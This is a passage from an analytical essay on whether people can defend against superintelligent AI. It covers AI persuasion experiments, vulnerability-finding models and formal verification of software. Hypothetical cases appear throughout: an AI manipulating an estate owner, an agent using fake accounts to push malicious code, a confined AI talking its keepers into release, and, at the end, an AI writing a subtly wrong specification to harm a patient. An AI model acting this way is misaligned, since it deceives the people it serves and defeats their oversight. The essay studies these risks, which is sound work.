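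The paper originally reported that the details also made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive than it was without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected interval runs from slightly less persuasive to more than twice as persuasive. In the much larger British experiments, personalisation added less than half a point on average. So an attacker may not need to know much about people's values to change their opinions, though this doesn't settle what a defender needs to know.

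AI can also outdo very good human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after two coaching sessions with the same AI and still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

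The listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

AI can also change what people do. In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. It also reports that the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on behaviour. A guard who only asked the owner about her opinions could therefore miss a change in what she was about to do.

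The changes in these experiments were much smaller than the one in the fortress example. Participants moved a slider on a policy question or gave away some pence, and most of the change wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Costello's participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, whereas the owner gives up the purpose of her life.

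Repeated conversations might influence people more than a single one. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of conversations in which people discussed one topic, such as climate change or anxiety about maths, with the same AI model over four weeks. This is closer to living with an AI adviser, but the topics are still far from anyone's basic goals. Direct evidence about Dai's case may never exist, because an experiment that tried to talk people out of loving their grandchildren would be unethical.

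Peterson and colleagues doubted that a confined superintelligence could talk its keepers into releasing it. The results give this view some support, since most people moved only part of the way and then drifted back. But the experiments also show that how well people resist skilled humans is a poor guide to how well they resist AI, and the models tested were not superintelligent.

### Honesty, delay and a second opinion

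Societies already protect people from bad persuasion without a theory of what those people value. Many countries give customers a few days to cancel a purchase from a doorstep salesman. Wills usually need witnesses, and surgeons have to explain the risks before they operate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a right against manipulation, and thinks a rough definition would be good enough if it covered the forms a government should regulate.

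Researchers can also use a good procedure as a standard for comparison. A deliberative poll asks a sample of citizens for their views before and after they study an issue and discuss it with one another. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed proposals from such polls with an AI. A model does well if it changes people's views in the same way the deliberative polls did. Researchers can apply this test without deciding which policy is right, but they do have to accept that deliberative polls are a good way to form opinions.

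Procedural rules would catch a lot of misconduct. An AI agent trying to slip malicious code into a software project might create fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anyone who checked the accounts could recognise the trickery and peer pressure without knowing why the maintainer writes software or what else he or she cares about.

Suppose the fortress owner adopts four rules while she still wants to provide for her grandchildren. Anyone who writes to her about the estate must say only what they believe to be true, and must disclose who they are and what they stand to gain. Before signing anything, she must wait six months and get an independent adviser's agreement.

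Honesty has the best experimental support. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, partly because it often ended up arguing against them. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them even without that instruction. But even with the instruction, GPT-4o could mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context, which is called *paltering*. A philosophical argument may also contain hardly any facts to check, and an AI that believes its own false claims is still being honest.

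Disclosure helps less. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive. In any case, the owner already knows who wrote to her and why.

The six-month wait would have undone most of the influence in the political experiments, where about 14 per cent of the AI's effect survived. But those effects came from dozens of claims made in a single sitting. The owner has one written argument, which she can reread until she knows it by heart, and the AI can write to her again.

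A second opinion can undo manipulation. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. A corrective conversation straight afterwards lowered it by 19.2, leaving them more sceptical than when they began. However, the AI giving the correction could identify which claims were false. Dai says only that the argument is extremely convincing to its target, so an adviser who saw the mistake might still save the estate.

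More advisers would help if they made different mistakes. Suppose each has a one in five chance of falling for the argument. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that three of them all fall for it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or less than one in a hundred. If the argument exploits a weakness that all three share, the chance could be as high as one in five. Human advisers share a great deal, and so do AI advisers whose makers trained them on similar data.

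In the hardest version of Dai's case, everyone shares the weakness. The AI is sincere and open about what it wants, the owner waits six months, and every adviser agrees with her. She follows all four rules and still loses the estate to a bad argument, so checking whether the rules were followed cannot show that she is a victim.

Knowing the owner's values may still not be enough. A guard with a complete and accurate list of what she valued before the letter arrived would see that giving the estate to an AI conflicts with it. But if an eighteenth-century planter read a pamphlet against slavery and freed the people he had enslaved, his decision might conflict just as badly with what he had valued until then. A guard who enforced people's earlier values would stop both of them, and one who checked only the procedure would let both go ahead. To stop only the owner, the guard has to know that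 the letter is wrong and the pamphlet is right.

A defender of Dai could reply that the list should contain what the owner would value if she knew more and thought for longer, as in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Carroll and colleagues include that idea among their eight standards, but object that somebody has to choose which version of a person has authority over the others. The guard would also have to work out whether the argument in the letter would still convince her after that extra thought.

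## Can defenders keep up, and would proofs settle the matter?

Most break-ins exploit ordinary mistakes, such as a programmer's failure to check the length of a file, and attackers rarely need a letter that would fool a philosopher. Dai's other reason for giving up Szabo's position concerned these ordinary attacks. He thought that, outside cryptography, the economics of security favour the attacker. If he was right, people could lose what they own without an attacker having to change their minds.

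### One mistake is enough

The usual argument for that view is a matter of counting, because a defender has to deal with every flaw and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has N flaws. The defender finds and repairs each one with probability d, and the attacker finds each one with probability a. If their successes are independent, the chance that the attacker ends up with at least one unrepaired flaw is

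1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ᴺ.

If a program has 100 flaws and a defender repairs 90 per cent of them, a much lazier attacker who finds only 10 per cent still gets in 63 per cent of the time. To bring this below 10 per cent, the defender has to repair 99 of the 100 flaws, and the last few are usually the hardest to find. In cryptography, a defender could reduce the attacker's chances by as much by adding a few bits to the key.

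The formula assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI model and the defender runs it first, the attacker will mostly find flaws that the defender has already fixed. Anthropic tried to give defenders this head start in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public but let selected organisations use it to check important software. Within a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in Firefox 148.

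The people who maintain open-source software, many of them volunteers, could not work at that speed. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 flaws. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Nobody outside Anthropic had looked at most of the 23,019 reported flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, though the 1,900 were probably not a random sample. The model was much worse at judging how serious a flaw was. It rated eight of the published flaws critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring. In one case, the attacker would already have needed a privileged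 internal credential, which is hard to see from the source code. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" about the small number of patched flaws and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

Attackers gain from the same abilities. Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of the 250 trials, Help Net Security reports, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 managed two. The test was easier than a real attack, because every trial began from a known crash and Anthropic had removed the browser's other protections. But the company also turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into full control of a machine, in less than a day and for under $2,000. Someone who learns of a flaw when its maintainer does could have an attack ready well before the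 average patch is released.

AI can speed up repairs too. Techzine reports that business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, another Anthropic product. Defenders can also shrink the part of a program that strangers can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Claude found 4,500 lines of experimental code in OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access. Anyone could reach this code before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. After the developers' changes, strangers could no longer reach about 20 per cent of the code. If the 100 flaws in the example were spread evenly, putting a fifth of them out of the attacker's reach would lower the chance of a break-in only modestly, from 63 to 55 per cent, but defenders wouldn't have to find any of the flaws.

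These results support Dai's pessimism about software that few people are paid to maintain. That pessimism fits Mozilla less well, because Mozilla had enough staff to repair flaws as fast as the model found them. The attacker's advantage in 2026 came largely from a shortage of people to do repairs, so it need not be permanent.

### Can anyone tilt the balance?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thinks that people can choose technologies that favour defence. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in which developers and funders selectively speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as better air filtration against pandemics and secure software against intruders. He argued that where defence is easy, people can live by voluntary arrangements without a powerful protector. Dai's Friendly AI that secures everyone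 by taking over the world would be such a protector.

Dai disagrees about the odds. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he listed "likely offense dominance" as something that devalues this strategy. The entry is a single line, so the reasoning given here is a reconstruction. If attackers keep their lead no matter what defenders build, building defences faster only postpones the loss. Defenders against an engineered disease, for example, have to protect every city, because the disease only has to get past one city's precautions.

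Software may be the best place for Buterin's side to win, because a defender can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws without finding them one by one. The tool for this is *formal verification*. An engineer writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do or never do, and then a mathematical proof that the program meets it on every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. In the formula, a proof sets d to 1 for every flaw the specification covers, and the attacker's chance of finding one falls to zero. Buterin considers verification an important defence against cyberattacks but not a cure for everything, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

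### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Formal verification used to be rare because it took so much work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Verifying it took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). That article describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

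The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these programs would finish normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failure of any check written into them. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could never cover them all.

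RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden Errors in Software") reports that the proofs ran to about 180 million lines and were checked by a separate tool, Rocq. In the process, Claude found bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired some of the programs and proved the repaired versions correct.

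The guarantee covers only compiled programs for the RISC-V family of processors, running one task at a time with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux. It does not cover a phone with a different processor, or any part of a library that the test programs do not use. A covered program can also finish normally and still give the wrong answer. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy the theorem unless its test also checked the picture.

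The comparison with seL4 therefore makes the newer work look more impressive than it is. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what a detailed description of its behaviour requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. A closer comparison may be the protocol behind the messaging service Signal. According to Inc. Russia, a tool built by university researchers verified the protocol in half a day for less than $500, while an earlier project of the same kind took three specialists five months. Even allowing for differences between the projects, proofs have become much cheaper.

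Large programs remain difficult to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as safer candidates for verification and recommends using other protections as well, especially for larger programs.

### Proofs about the world

Some researchers want to extend this method to AI systems and the physical world. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed "provably safe AI" in September 2023. In May 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including both of them, set out a broader family of approaches under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It relies on a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then checks a proof that the AI's plan meets the specification in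 every situation the world model allows. Where certainty is impossible, it can check that the risk is below some small bound ε:

P(breach | plan, world model) ≤ ε.

As with Szabo's postconditions, the AI's motives do not matter, because a proof that contains a mistake or a trick will fail the check. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) applies this idea to chips, door locks, voting and money. Dai brought back the fortress and the servant in the discussion of this proposal.

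For example, a proof about a hospital pump can be correct and still not protect the patient. The pump gives a painkiller whenever the patient presses a button, and the doctors want no more than 10 milligrams in an hour. An engineer specifies that the doses in each clock hour must add up to at most 10 milligrams. The program keeps a running total, resets it to zero at the start of each clock hour, and refuses any dose that would take the total above 10. The proof is that the total starts each clock hour at zero and no dose can take it above 10, so no clock hour contains more than 10 milligrams.

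The patient receives 10 milligrams at 9:55 and another 10 at 10:05, for a total of 20 milligrams in ten minutes. The program has met its specification, and the proof contains no error. But the engineer proved that the dose stays within the limit during each clock hour, while the doctors wanted the limit to hold over any sixty minutes.

The obvious fix, counting all doses from the last sixty minutes, works until the clocks go forward in spring. A dose given one minute ago then appears to be 61 minutes old, so the pump can immediately give another 10 milligrams. This time the specification was right, but the world model assumed, wrongly, that the pump's clock always tracks elapsed time.

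Neither repair required a theory of what patients want, but the limit of 10 is harder to defend without one. A dying patient may prefer a higher dose, with its extra risk, to a longer life in pain. Another patient, who hopes to be awake when her daughter visits, may want a lower dose. A proof can't establish which dose is right, and a limit that is right for both patients has to depend on what each values.

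### Infrastructure first

Dai made the same kind of objection on a much larger scale in August 2024. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, he doubted that anyone could yet formalise what makes a social system desirable. He did not think philosophers were progressing fast enough to change this in time, although AI might eventually help them.

Dai's other doubt came from cryptography. He had already told Szabo that a scheme can meet a formal definition of security and still fail, and he now added that the proofs themselves are sometimes wrong. He expected a proof that an AI is Friendly to be much harder to get right. Cryptographers had decades to correct their proofs, and he did not think there would be that much time to correct this one.

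Omohundro expected AI systems to attack voting, banking and communications within a few years, at a speed that only AI-powered defences could match. Those defences would need rules, and hostile AIs would exploit any rules that nobody had proved robust. He thought societies could settle the deeper questions later through processes such as voting, provided those processes worked. Engineers could therefore start by formalising mechanisms such as prediction markets and quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on a question takes n² credits, so three votes take nine.

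Dai replied that this was much less ambitious than he had understood the proposal to be. It cited forecasts of superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029, so he had thought it was a plan for keeping society safe at that point. He granted that proving a voting scheme runs correctly was more feasible, but said it would not stop AI-created bioweapons or address the worry he had just raised. He could not see how the programme offered an alternative to pausing AI development.

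Omohundro said the ambition was low only at first, because nobody can trust a contract that runs on breakable hardware. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause and would welcome one, but he expected it to gain little time, which he thought people would have to use to build provable infrastructure anyway. In one of the end states he described, people have total freedom as long as they do not harm others or the infrastructure. Dai suggested focusing on the nearer problems and asked whether any expert in formal methods thought it feasible to define such classes of attack soon.

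Omohundro has a good argument for securing systems before dealing with manipulation. If an attacker can change the totals in an election, it hardly matters whether the attacker can also mislead the voters. But if engineers secure the count and an AI then persuades 60 of 100 voters with an argument that is false and irresistible, the verified system will still count their votes perfectly. Better vote-counting doesn't answer Dai's original question, which was how to tell this argument from an honest campaign.

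### A bet on a lock

One project proposed in *Provably Safe AI* was a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Engineers would simulate designs for the lock and ways of picking it, then prove that none of those ways could succeed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who had declined to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper, called this a "beautifully compact crux". He offered to bet up to $10,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2026 either nobody would have tried to make one, or the attempt would have failed in design, in manufacture or because someone picked the lock.

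Omohundro declined to bet because he was saying that people should do these projects, not that they would. Ben Goldhaber accepted, at odds that would let him break even if the chance of success were one in eleven. The two bettors agreed that at least three consistent copies of the lock would have to exist, so that damage to one could not end a test early.

They also had to decide what counts as picking the lock. One reader asked about a custom device that works the lock in a way no locksmith has thought of, and thought a robot arm that takes the key from its owner's pocket probably shouldn't count. Another thought defining "pick" was a large part of the problem the bet was meant to test, and advised leaving that to a trusted third party. Hatfield-Dodds nominated one of the people who run LessWrong, with a vote of the site's team as a backup. So a bet on whether engineers could define and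 prove a security property depended on human judgement about what the property meant.

Goldhaber later told Hatfield-Dodds that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede. The bet comes due at the end of this month. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, his win will be better evidence of what engineers choose to work on than of whether such a lock is possible.

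### Objections to the proofs themselves

Computers have largely dealt with one of the two worries in Dai's remark about cryptography, that the proof is wrong. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. Checkers have had bugs too. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean, the language of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has several versions of its checker in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

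Other objections concern neural networks, the tables of numbers inside modern AI systems. One way to prove a limit on a program's output is to follow the range of values that each step could produce. Omohundro gave a simple example of how this goes wrong. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a method that ignores the fact that both terms are the same number gives a range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or −1 to 1. Over the billions of steps in a large network, such errors grow until the range is useless. Better methods keep track of how the values are related, but the computation this requires grows quickly.

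Omohundro proposed having the network write a small program, with a proof, to do the dangerous job, rather than trying to prove anything about the network itself. A critic in the same discussion thought that requiring this for every potentially dangerous use would make an AI hopelessly uncompetitive. That objection is weaker now than in 2024, at least for software, because Claude can produce hundreds of such proofs in weeks. It still applies to a robot nurse, whose work nobody knows how to reduce to a small program.

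Hardware can also behave in ways that the world model leaves out. In the "Rowhammer" attack, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so often that bits in the neighbouring rows change, although no instruction has accessed them. Omohundro would extend the model to include the chip's electromagnetic behaviour. That would deal with Rowhammer, but an adversary could then look for something the larger model omits, such as a factory worker who alters the chips. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, criticizes formal verification on more practical grounds. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on it, and that the company's own tests later found more faults in the verified code.

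Hatfield-Dodds argued that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people around it, and asked what a specification for a biology laboratory would look like. The specification would have to block dangerous results without blocking researchers who study dangerous organisms to protect people from them. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI usually reply by proposing to prove something narrower, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make any pathogen on a list. Such a synthesiser would be useful, and engineers can specify it without a theory of the good. But someone still has to write the list, and an attacker can design a pathogen that is not on it.

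### Who writes the specification?

Kleppmann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part will be the specification, where people have to ask whether the property they proved is the one they cared about. In a later, related experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. The model found eight bugs when it had to work out the rules itself and argue informally that the code obeyed them, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

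The difference makes a specification look more useful than it is, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the bug violated, which indicated where to look. An engineer with a new program doesn't have that hint. Still, the model could reason well about whether code followed a rule, but was much less reliable at discovering the rule itself.

Models are improving at that as well. In a version of the test where they reviewed the code without being told the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models remembered some of the older bugs from their training, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model could recall. To find those, it had to infer the programmers' intent from the code.

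An AI that can infer a programmer's intentions can also draft the specification. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes start-ups that hope to verify much of the world's software with AI. Metz notes that somebody must first define how each program should behave, but designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people use it. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run a verification company, warn in Inc. Russia that developers who let AI write their specifications may feel safer than they are.

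Easily produced proofs therefore weaken Dai's claim on two of its three readings. A defender with a proved program need not know the attacker's goals. The goals of the machine that wrote the program don't matter either, as long as the specification covers everything the user cares about. The specification has to include what the protected party wants. For a file decoder, that takes a few lines which anyone can read, but the pump's specification took two corrections and a judgement about pain.

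If people hand that judgement to an AI as well, its goals matter again. An AI with a reason to harm the patient could write "for every hour on the clock" in the specification, without hiding a flaw in the program or cheating the proof checker. The hospital would then receive a valid proof that the pump met its specification, even though the pump could still harm the patient.
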